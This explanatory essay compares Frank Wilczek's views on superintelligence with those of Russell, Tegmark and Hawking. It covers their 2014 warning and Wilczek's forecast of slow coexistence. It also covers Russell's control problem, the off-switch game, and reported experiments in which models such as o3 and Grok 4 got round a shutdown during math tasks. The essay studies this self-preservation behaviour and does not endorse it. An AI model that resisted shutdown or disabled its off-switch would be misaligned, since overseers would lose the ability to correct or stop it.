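# Frank Wilczek on superintelligence, compared with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking

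## The warning the four signed together in 2014

Frank Wilczek is an American theoretical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. He has also spoken and written about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In the spring of 2014 he signed a short opinion piece on its dangers with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His later writing is calmer than theirs, though in October 2025 he and Russell both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The 2014 article is a baseline for comparing the four because they all signed it.

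Of the four, only Russell worked on AI by profession in 2014. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Hawking, who died in 2018, was a Cambridge physicist known for his work on quantum gravity. He advised the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, in March 2014, a month before the article came out. Wilczek's connection with AI was through the same institute. The Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute* lists him on the institute's scientific advisory board, along with Russell and Hawking.

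In the body of the article, the four write of machines with "superhuman intelligence" and never use the word "superintelligence". They use "singularity" for a rapid, runaway process, also called an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and far surpass human intelligence. They credit the idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965, and the word to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Vinge (1993) used the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

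The control problem is how people can keep authority over machines more capable than themselves. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), describes it more starkly as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". Some writers treat it as part of the singularity. Reid, in *Expert Comment*, a Liverpool Hope University note on Hawking's warnings, defined the singularity as the point where AI exceeds human intellectual capacity and control. But rapid improvement and loss of control can happen separately. Machines might improve each other very fast and still do as people ask, and people might lose control of machines that had improved slowly over decades.

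### How the article came about

The film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, prompted the article. It opened in American cinemas in April 2014. Depp plays a Berkeley AI professor whom activists shoot because they fear superintelligent machines. Before he dies, his mind passes into a quantum supercomputer, where it soon exceeds human abilities and threatens to take over the world. Russell, a Berkeley AI professor himself, recalls shrinking down in his seat in a Boston cinema. The Huffington Post published the article on 19 April, and The Independent printed it in Britain on 1 May as Hawking, Russell and colleagues' *Stephen Hawking* (2014). Russell calls it a review of the film, but it is a poor one, since it mentions the film only in the opening lines and in one later aside.

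Much of the text was older than the film. In November 2013 Russell had spoken at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people without scientific training. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and picked superintelligent AI. The article's best-known sentence, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, comes from that talk.

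The passages on the far future follow *Life As We Know It*, an essay Tegmark wrote alone for Edge's annual question of 2013. In it he argued that physics permits better computers than brains, cited Good and then Vinge, and imagined machines that outsmart markets, out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders. Nothing in the warning's wording points to Hawking or Wilczek in the same way. Tegmark also seems to have gathered the signatures. In *COSMIC QUEST*, a 2014 interview with him, Naff wrote that he had "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to give the warning.

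### The argument, step by step

The four begin with the pace of progress. Self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri are, in their view, symptoms of an "IT arms race" driven by unprecedented investment, and the coming decades will probably make these achievements look small. Turning to the benefits, they argue that human intelligence produced everything civilisation has to offer, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. An end to war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. Their phrase "success in creating AI" is a little imprecise here, because they counted Siri as AI a paragraph earlier and must now mean something far more capable.

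They then discuss the risks from the nearest to the most distant, starting with two that don't require superintelligence. The first is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Militaries were considering them in 2014, and the four mention that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. The second risk is economic. Drawing on *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, they write that AI may bring both great wealth and great dislocation.

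The four argue from physics that superintelligence is possible. Brains are arrangements of particles that compute, and no physical law makes the brain's arrangement the best one possible, so other arrangements could carry out more advanced computations. This is a good argument for anyone who accepts that thinking is something matter does. But the four introduce it by saying that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is too strong, because the speed of light and the heat that computation gives off limit any machine. The argument supports the narrower claim that the limits need not lie at the level of the human brain. It also leaves open how hard the better arrangements are to find, and engineers could need five centuries to build a machine that physics permits.

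The four then consider the possibility of runaway self-improvement. A machine that beat people at every cognitive task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. This reasoning suggests that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Whether the process explodes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long each round of building and testing takes. The four discuss neither factor and write only that an explosive transition "is possible", and that it may play out differently from the film.

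Tegmark had gone further in his Edge essay. He thought it "quite clear" that the effects would be explosive if superhuman AI came at all. He also wrote that such machines could "rapidly" design better ones, whereas the joint text describes them improving their design "repeatedly". Nobody has explained these small changes, but the softer wording meant that Wilczek, who later expected a slow transition, could sign without contradicting himself.

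The four then imagine technology that outsmarts financial markets and develops weapons people cannot even understand. They write that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". The short-term concern fits the weapons and the jobs, where the danger lies in what the general or company directing the machine wants. The long-term concern is the control problem. If a machine can outwit anybody who tries to correct it, giving it to a decent owner is not enough to make it safe. The article does not explain why a very capable machine would resist correction or pursue anything its makers dislike. Russell in particular spent the following years supplying that part of the case.

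The comparison with aliens comes last. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would answer "OK, call us when you get here", but the four thought people were responding to AI in more or less that way. The comparison comes from Russell's Dulwich talk. In his later version, the aliens email humanity and receive an out-of-office reply.

The comparison to approaching aliens shows well why a long warning is a reason to start preparing, even when nobody knows what the visitors want. But aliens would be on their way whatever people did, while a superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it. Russell makes this distinction in his book, where he calls AI "something over which we have some say". The joint article does not make it, nor does it discuss whether to build such machines at all, which became the subject of the 2025 call.

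### What the article leaves out

The article commits its signatories to very little, though many readers took it as a prophecy of doom. It gives no date for superintelligence. The "coming decades" refer to AI progress in general, and the "few decades" to the arrival of the imaginary aliens. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) was bolder. Its abstract begins by forecasting that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. In the version of the alien story Russell had told in Dulwich, the aliens gave thirty to fifty years' notice.

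The article gives no probability either, and recommends no policy beyond more research. The four report the proposed weapons treaty without endorsing it, and they close by telling everyone to ask what can be done now, but don't answer that themselves. The article also leaves out a budget and a question that Tegmark had included in his Edge essay. He wrote there that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity "in our lifetime", it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do about it. He also asked whether a singularity was something to work for or against.

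The call for research is easier to accept because it needs only four premises: superintelligence is possible, it might come within decades, the outcome might be terrible, and hardly anyone is working on the problem. Someone who gives the runaway a one in fifty chance can accept all four. The premise about timing is the most open to attack. If superintelligence is centuries away, research on controlling it may be wasted, because nobody can yet study the machines. Some AI researchers took roughly this view of such fears in general. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes one who did not worry about the danger "for the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars".

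The premise about neglect has a different kind of weakness. It may well have been true, but those who asserted it had an interest in the remedy. The four write that little serious research goes on outside non-profit institutes, and they name four of these. One is the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's own. Another is the Cambridge centre, and the University of Cambridge (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell on the centre's advisory board in a notice of 6 May. The author notes under the article mention none of these ties.

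### Two printings and a headline

The two printings differ only in small ways that don't affect the argument. In the Huffington Post text, which the blog post *BEWARE OF SUPER MACHINES* (2014) reproduces, the aliens send a "text message" and the non-profit institutes are "small". The Independent has "message" instead and omits "small". Its longest cut is in the last sentence, where it drops "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" from the appeal to all of us.

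The headline had more effect, since The Huffington Post's was about complacency while The Independent's opened with Hawking's name, and the press largely did the same. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* mentions the other three only further down. In *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster*, Asaro announced a Huffington Post video debate with Tegmark among the guests, and even that debate presented the warning as Hawking's.

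The website io9 ran the headline that AI "could be" our "worst mistake in history". In the Daily Dot piece *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, Klee objected that readers had skipped over the word "could", and that the four wanted more attention to long-term outcomes, not an end to AI research. He was right, but the headline made a worse error by presenting AI itself as the possible mistake. In the sentence the headline drew on, the four warn against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

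Some of the research they asked for soon followed. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in 2015 it awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, mainly for work on AI safety. It is impossible to tell how much of this the article brought about, because Tegmark and others were campaigning in several ways at once. The article's phrases lasted. Hawking later helped to launch a £10 million AI research centre in Cambridge, which the university reported as *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, and Russell's first BBC Reith Lecture, in 2021, was titled *The Biggest Event in Human History*.

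### What four signatures can show

The signatures show that each man accepted the text well enough to defend it in public, but not how likely he thought a runaway was, how soon he expected one, or which of the dangers worried him most. A joint text also tends towards what the most cautious signatory will accept, and this one is full of "may", "might" and "potentially".

On their own, the signatories soon sounded different from the article and from one another. That September, Tegmark (2014) argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that designing a superintelligence to safeguard humanity and its values might be even harder than it appears. In a BBC interview reported in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, Hawking said, without the qualifier "possible", that AI "would take off on its own" once humans had developed it. Wilczek told a study group at an American law school that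 he worried about "malignant AI". According to the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *We are They. They are Us*, he meant military AI in particular, including private AI armies that might one day take over the world, so his worry was largely about who controls the machines.

The article is a fair guide to what Russell and Tegmark thought in 2014, because its main passages match what each had already said alone. It is a weak guide to Wilczek's views, since it shows that he took superintelligence seriously and wanted more research on its risks but reveals almost nothing about what he thought on speed and control.

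## Wilczek's case for slow change and coexistence

Wilczek explained his view most fully in two works from 2019, *The Unity of Intelligence*, an essay for John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, and *Ecology of Intelligence*, a July talk to Brockman's Edge group. He argues in both that machines will eventually overtake human minds, since nothing in physics prevents it. But he expects this to take so long that people and machines will have time to adapt to each other. His calm depends largely on this forecast of slow change.

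### Mind from matter

Wilczek opens the essay by asking whether an AI can be conscious, creative or evil. He says it would be very surprising if the answers were not "Yes, Yes, and Yes".

Wilczek reasons from two premises. The first, which the biologist Francis Crick proposed in 1994 as the "astonishing hypothesis", is that mind emerges from matter. The second is that matter is what physicists understand it to be. If both are true, the human mind comes from physical processes that people understand and could in principle reproduce. An engineer who copied or accurately simulated those processes, and connected the result to senses and muscles, would reproduce everything observable about human intelligence. He concludes that natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence", meaning that the brain is one of many thinking machines that could be made from matter.

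Wilczek supports the first premise by pointing out that neuroscientists have never needed anything beyond brain activity to explain what they observe. He also argues from physics that if thoughts had a force of their own, some experiment should have detected it by now. Physicists who run delicate experiments shield their equipment from stray magnetic fields and correct for passing cars and tiny earthquakes, but they have never had to allow for what people nearby are thinking. On the second premise, Wilczek (2016) had already said in *Power Over Nature* that physicists understand matter well enough for "all engineering purposes". In the 2019 talk he added that they have tested its laws in conditions far more extreme than a brain's mild temperatures and densities.

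The 2014 article mostly assumed this idea, whereas Wilczek gives evidence for it. He says he would be wrong if human heads contained a large new physical effect that decades of experiments have missed.

The argument works well for creativity and evil, which people judge by behaviour, but it is weaker for consciousness. In the talk, Wilczek said that most physicists think consciousness is an epiphenomenon, meaning a by-product with no effects of its own. If so, the experiments he cites cannot show which machines are conscious, because consciousness would not affect the results. In the essay, he writes only that he would have as much reason to call an artificial copy of a brain conscious as to call another person conscious. That seems fair for a faithful copy, but it doesn't settle whether a machine with a very different design would be conscious.

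### What machines and brains each do better

None of this gives a date, so Wilczek compares the hardware of machines and brains. In the essay, he credits machines with six advantages and brains with five.

| Advantage | Held by | Wilczek's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Machines | Electrons in a circuit move faster than chemical signals in a brain |
| Size | Machines | A neuron is about 10 microns across; artificial parts are approaching molecular size, some 10,000 times smaller |
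| Stability | Machines | Digital memory can stay exact, while analogue memory erodes |
| Duty cycle | Machines | Machines need no food or sleep, and they do not die |
| Modularity | Machines | Engineers can plug in a new sense, such as ultraviolet vision; the human immune system resists implants |
| Quantum readiness | Machines | A quantum processor could be one more module, but it would not suit a warm, wet brain |
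| Three-dimensionality | Brains | Chips are nearly flat |
| Self-repair | Brains | Brains work around many injuries; computers often need a repair or a restart |
| Connectivity | Brains | Each neuron has several hundred connections, a computer unit only a handful |
| Development | Brains | Brain cells multiply, link up and then lose the links that prove useless |
| Integration | Brains | Natural selection has fitted eyes, hands and speech to the brain over millions of years |

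Wilczek's figure for speed is too high. He compares a transistor's 10 billion operations a second with the roughly 40 frames a second at which people can still tell that a film is a series of stills. He puts the ratio at close to a billion in the essay, and at a billion "at least, plus an order of magnitude" in the talk, but 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million. The error hardly matters, since a 250-million-fold lead is still enormous.

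A more serious problem is that he compares single parts. By his own account, a brain has tens of billions of neurons. If each fires a few tens of times a second, together they produce roughly a trillion signals a second. A chip also has billions of transistors, so we can't infer much from the speed of a single part about whether the brain or the chip is more capable.

Wilczek thinks engineers can already see how to match most of the brain's advantages. They know how to stack circuits in three dimensions and work around defects. Cameras already outdo eyes, which reduce the visible spectrum to three crude averages and miss polarisation. The hard part is getting what the camera records into the processor quickly and in a usable form.

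He considers the remaining two advantages, connectivity and development, the most profound. In the talk he says that each unit has about a hundred connections in a chip and thousands in a brain. Those figures are higher than the essay's, but in both accounts the brain leads by a factor of tens or more. The brain gets so many connections through development. An infant's neurons multiply exponentially and form far more connections than the child will keep. Interacting with the world then strengthens some and removes others. Wilczek says engineers have nothing like this because they cannot make sophisticated parts that reproduce themselves. Artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, also learn by adjusting connections, but he thought real brains were on "another scale altogether".

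Wilczek's argument is about the substrate, the physical material and design on which a mind runs, and it is most open to attack there. The connections in an artificial neural network are usually numbers in a computer's memory, so a flat chip with few wires per transistor can run a network with as many connections as the memory can hold. Software is also easy to reproduce, since anyone with the file can copy a trained network, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

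Wilczek's own first argument supports this objection. When Brockman asked him in the talk whether one would simply replicate the brain, he answered, "Replicate its function." If function is what matters, a machine has to do what the brain's connections do but need not grow them in the same way. Wilczek could reply that imitating connections in software takes time and energy. He would be right, but his argument would then depend on how much time and energy computing requires, and both have often fallen fast.

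### "Decades, if not centuries"

In the talk, Wilczek said that neither a singularity nor AI "outstripping human intelligence" was imminent, because "the engineering substrate just isn't there". He then said that anyone waiting for quantum computers to create a singularity was misguided, and added, "That crossover, fortunately, will take decades, if not centuries."

Wilczek probably used "that crossover" to mean the overtaking of human intelligence in general, although the phrase comes straight after his remark on quantum computing and so may refer only to a singularity that quantum computers bring about. In the essay he guesses that engineering will need "many decades" but "few centuries" to catch up with the brain, unless war, climate change or plague halts progress. When the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that this would happen, but slowly, Wilczek said yes. His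 "fortunately" suggests that he agreed with his three co-signatories that an early crossover would be dangerous.

The forecast is a judgement about how hard the missing engineering is, and Wilczek writes that the exact timescale is impossible to predict, "or, at least, beyond me". It fits predictions he had made a few years earlier for the next hundred years. According to Science News' *Nobel laureate foresees mind-expanding future of physics*, these included three-dimensional, self-repairing computers and "self-assembling, self-reproducing, and autonomously creative machines". These are nearly the same abilities that he later said only brains had.

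The same predictions include projects in which machines start from raw materials and, with little human supervision, build other machines, including "titanic computers". This looks much like the runaway in the 2014 article. Wilczek's case for coexistence depends on such a process staying slow once it begins, but he does not explain why it would. Even if the crossover were two centuries away, it might take only a month.

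His list of human advantages gives some support to the case for slow change. If connectivity, self-repair and skilled hands are separate engineering problems, machines should overtake people in one ability after another over many years. But this argument applies only until machines reach human level, and the 2014 article was mainly about what happens afterwards.

In 2014 Wilczek told the journalist James Hamblin that "a real problem" might be ten, 20 or 30 years away, then added, "It might be five." Utopia or Dystopia's *The Kingdom of Machines* quotes this as a warning that intelligent machines would soon threaten human existence. The remark seems to contradict his long forecast, and he may have become more relaxed by 2019. But a real problem could arise before superintelligence, and the danger that worried him most did not require it.

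### The ecology of intelligence

If the crossover is as distant as Wilczek thinks, people will live beside increasingly capable machines for several generations. He calls this an ecology of intelligence. It would include autonomous machines, intelligence spread across networks, and people with smartphones and, later, more intimate devices. He says children who use such devices from the start will be "cyborgs from the very beginning" and think differently from today's adults. He considers a few decades a reasonable time for political and economic institutions to adjust, though it is very short for biological evolution.

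Wilczek therefore objects to talk of "us versus them". He argues that machines are human creations, will be part of society, and will differ from one another as much as a soldier does from a servant. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) had already written that AI is "not the product of an alien invasion" and reflects the values of the culture that makes it. This is compatible with the alien comparison he had put his name to a year earlier, as long as that comparison was meant only as an argument for preparing early.

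The long coexistence matters most for morality. Wilczek calls the idea that anyone can program morality "very misguided". People walk, learn languages and see in three dimensions without knowing how, because they learned these skills by dealing with the world. They also learn morality by dealing with the world and other people, but they understand even less about how they learn it or what it is. If nobody can write down the rules of morality, programmers can't put them into a machine. Machines will then have to learn morality by experience while people learn to live with them.

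In the discussion after the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that self-driving cars were already ten times better than human drivers, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the figure was "way off base". Wilczek said the exchange showed the danger of trying to solve complicated problems without practical experience.

Wilczek makes a good case against writing a moral code in advance, but learning by experience has its own difficulties. It works when people can see a mistake and survive it, as they usually can with a faulty car. They might not get a second attempt with a machine that could outwit everyone. Children are also born with feelings, such as affection and a wish for approval, that make them easier to teach, and a machine may have no equivalent. A machine that learns from people could also learn to deceive them just as well as it learns to treat them decently.

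Wilczek also sees coexistence as only a stage. He writes that the advantages of machines "appear permanent" while those of brains "appear transient", and he expects "cyborgs and superminds" to lead the later evolution of intelligence. Space exploration will also favor them, because human bodies need water, varied food and protection from radiation.

He ends with *Odd John*, a 1935 novel by Olaf Stapledon in which a superhuman mutant fondly calls *Homo sapiens* "the Archaeopteryx of the spirit". Wilczek calls Archaeopteryx, an early birdlike dinosaur, "a noble creature, and a bridge to greater ones". But Archaeopteryx is extinct, and he doesn't discuss what would happen to people who stayed as they are. Some readers may find this ending more worrying than anything in the 2014 article.

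### Paranoid machines

In 2015, Wilczek found military AI the most alarming danger, and he based his argument on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions", meaning that reasoning tells people how to get what they want but does not determine what they want. Wilczek thinks this applies equally to machines: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." In his view, greater intelligence will not make a machine kind or cruel, so the important question is what motives people will give the most powerful machines.

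Armed forces will want machines that are alert to threats and good at fighting them. These values are sensible in a soldier, but Wilczek warns that if they go even slightly wrong they "slide into paranoia and aggression", and researchers could find they have made armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He admits that the incentives of powerful AI could go wrong in many ways, but he thought this one the most plausible because militaries are rich, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete with one another. The argument is strong because it requires only that a machine do too much of what its makers wanted, without a singularity or mysterious desires of its own.

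In the short story *Reality Bytes*, Wilczek (2015) turned the same worry into a mock history of future "AI wars". The narrator dismisses the old fear that superintelligent machines would turn on humanity: "For what do humans offer, that super AI would want?" The machines fight each other instead. In the first war, the delivery drones of two retailers, Amamart and Walazon, attack each other's warehouses, and 137 people die. In the second, the great powers' robot armies are superintelligent and paranoid, and teenage hackers eventually disarm them. The history turns out to be an advertisement for a virtual reality game, which is a reason not to read it as a forecast.

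Still, the drone war illustrates his co-signatories' worry more than the narrator admits. The owners gave their drones the goal of market dominance and then could not remove it. The goal was a misspecified objective, meaning that it left out something the owners cared about, and their inability to remove it is a small version of the control problem. The 137 deaths also illustrate that machines can kill people who are irrelevant to their goals.

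The Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law in Arizona lists four remedies that Wilczek discussed with its study group: international standards for AI, civilian review of military AI programmes, compulsory weaknesses that limit what the machines can do, and an end to secret research. He preferred ending secret research, comparing this to openness in computer security and reasoning that "most people are good" and will keep the others in check. But the competition that he says makes military AI dangerous also gives every army a reason to keep its research secret.

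Wilczek told the same group that AI with purposes of its own was still relatively far off. His immediate concern was systems that take people out of decisions, and he called human control "our safety net". He therefore did not want to give machines weapons and wait for them to learn restraint, although he expected them to become members of society.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell, Tegmark and Hawking signed it, and Wilczek appears to have signed it too. The letter went further than the 2014 article.

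### Later columns and the CERN interview

Wilczek continued to write about these subjects in newspaper columns. His own list, *Publications in the Wall Street Journal (Wilczek's Universe)*, includes "The Road to Self-Reproducing Machines" and "We Are All Cyborgs", both from 2021. It also includes two columns on AI for the South China Morning Post, "From physics to mind: where AI really came from" and "A Beautiful, Artificial Mind", dated 30 and 31 October 2024, the month John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

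Wilczek spoke more personally in Charitos's *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an interview for a newsletter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The interview is undated, but the label on a photograph suggests that it appeared in a December issue, probably no later than 2025. He may therefore have given it before or after October 2025, when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

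Wilczek told Charitos that he worked with ChatGPT every day and that it had changed his life. He said it made writing less lonely, gave him quick access to the literature, helped him move between disciplines and made him feel smarter. His work with ChatGPT is a small-scale example of the ecology of intelligence. He acknowledged dangers and said people could abuse the technology, but overall he saw "a very positive development". He did not mention military AI or the loss of control.

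He also thought the ChatGPT of the time lacked curiosity and did not notice its own mistakes, though he saw no fundamental reason machines had to stay that way. He thought the real milestone would be an AI that invented a game like chess, rather than only playing it as existing ones did. He expected machines to develop real curiosity and some self-awareness eventually, and when Charitos asked whether they would appreciate beauty, he answered, "If we teach them to, yes." This fits his view that machines will learn morality from living with people. But his own argument from Hume implies that a machine could learn to appreciate beauty without caring what happens to people.

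## Why Russell, Tegmark and Hawking feared losing control

Wilczek took from Hume the idea that intelligence does not give a machine its motives, and he worried most about the motives armies would give their machines. Russell starts from much the same idea, but he thinks even a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous in a capable enough machine. Tegmark agrees with Russell about goals and adds that people could become useless even if the machines work as intended. Hawking said less about goals than about how quickly machines could improve themselves.

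### Russell and the wrong purpose

Russell's essay for *Possible Minds*, *The Purpose Put Into the Machine*, takes its title from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960 Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and found out too late that this included his food and drink.

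AI researchers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI. He accepts that it has been increasingly successful, but expects it to become untenable in real-world uses, because people can rarely specify an objective completely and correctly.

One of Russell's examples is a machine whose task is to make the oceans less acidic, and which uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect. This would not require malice. If the objective mentions only acidity, any plan that makes the oceans slightly less acidic counts as an improvement, even if it uses up a great deal of oxygen. A weak machine would never find such a plan, but a more capable one might, so a misspecified objective gets more dangerous as the machine gets better at its task.

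Russell argues that people can't rely on being able to switch the machine off. He draws on an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which he sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a machine without a survival instinct can resist shutdown if it has an objective and understands that it can't achieve that objective once it is off. Russell compares relying on the off-switch to saying that anyone can beat the Go program AlphaGo just by making the right moves.

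In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from the same collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that such stories are self-refuting. They assume that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it first, and that a machine able to rewire brains couldn't work out what its makers meant. Pinker counts weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what people say as part of intelligence, so he thinks a brilliant machine would not make such basic mistakes.

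Pinker is right that a superintelligence would probably understand the request, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. Russell points out that nobody can tell from a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what people wanted and still pursue a different objective. Pinker's objection is stronger against the comic examples, such as Tegmark's car in Scientific American, which follows an order to reach the airport as fast as possible and delivers its passenger covered in vomit.

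In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that a machine with a goal would not necessarily resist shutdown. Staying on may help with almost any single goal, but a machine may have many goals, and some could favour shutdown. If it cares at all about human welfare, it would have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. Showing that machines would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause a catastrophe requires assumptions about which goals they have and how they weigh them.

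This is a gap in the short version of the argument. Russell could answer that engineers don't know how to specify a goal such as human welfare, so they can't count on a machine having it in the right form. But then the danger depends on how badly they fail, which the coffee argument alone can't establish.

The experiments so far don't settle the question either. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed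 the resistance entirely in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

Much like Russell's coffee-fetcher, the models kept working on their task. But clearer instructions mostly solved the problem, and nothing in the test could have caused serious harm. The test gives some support to Russell's account of why machines might resist shutdown, but very little to the prediction that people will be unable to stop them.

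### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compared this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which requires robots to preserve themselves. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that exists to help people already has a reason to stay in working order.

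His essay illustrates the learning with a small game. Harriet slightly prefers staples to paper clips, valuing a staple at 0.51 and a clip at 0.49. Her robot, Robby, does not know this and at first treats every exchange rate between the two as equally likely. Harriet makes two clips, two staples or one of each while Robby watches, and then Robby makes 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If Harriet makes two staples, Robby will infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robby will make 50 of each, worth 50. So her best move is to make one of each, even though she prefers staples. The rules give Harriet a reason to teach and Robby a reason to pay attention, without anyone having to write down her preferences.

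Real people are harder to read than Harriet. Russell admits that they are inconsistent and weak-willed and often fail at what they attempt. People who lose at chess usually did not want to lose, so a machine that took every action as evidence of a preference would often be wrong about what people want. Different people also want incompatible things, and some enjoy the suffering of others. Russell sensibly suggests giving that enjoyment no weight, but then somebody has to make a moral judgement before the machine starts learning.

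### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, makes the most precise case for uncertainty. A robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the user, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or press the off-switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the user but isn't sure what that is.

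Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −15, while the user knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Average result if the action is good | Average result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a user who never errs | +10 | 0 | 7 |
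| Defer to a user who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −6 | 2.4 |

If the user judges correctly, deferring is worth 7, because the action goes ahead only if it is good. That is 4.5 more than acting at once, and the difference is the expected harm that the user prevents (30% of 15). More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The robot keeps its off-switch because the user's decision provides information that the robot lacks.

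This depends on the user being a good judge. A user who is wrong 40% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth 2.4, slightly less than acting at once. With these numbers, there is no reason to defer once the user's error rate passes about 39%. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch.

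A flat error rate is harsher than the paper's own assumption that users make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. But in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, so the basic trade-off doesn't depend on either assumption.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the user's judgement. If it becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.75 and deferring to a perfect user is worth 9.5. A user error rate of just over 7% then removes the reason to defer. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect user and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to estimate the user's preferences from signals. If the user is imperfect, the robot will keep its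 off-switch only if it is uncertain.

I think this is the main weakness of the remedy, because a machine that learns about people will normally become more confident about what they want. If its confidence is justified, it does little harm by ignoring a mistaken user, but if it has learned the wrong thing, it will be hardest to correct when correction matters most. Russell replies that a machine can keep learning about human preferences without ever becoming completely certain. That is true, but the arithmetic shows that a little doubt protects the off-switch only if people seldom make mistakes.

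Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that in their game the user's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

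A later paper also co-written by Russell, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), exposed a further problem by dropping the assumption that the user knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine can detect which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely. Running the old code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and -1 on the new one. Running the new code has a payoff of 5 on the new system and -5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

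If the machine always asks permission, the user does best to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the machine sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and it has the same goals as she does. The problem would disappear if either side could tell the other everything, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the machine defer less. This matters for superintelligence, which would have a lot of information that it couldn't fully explain to its users.

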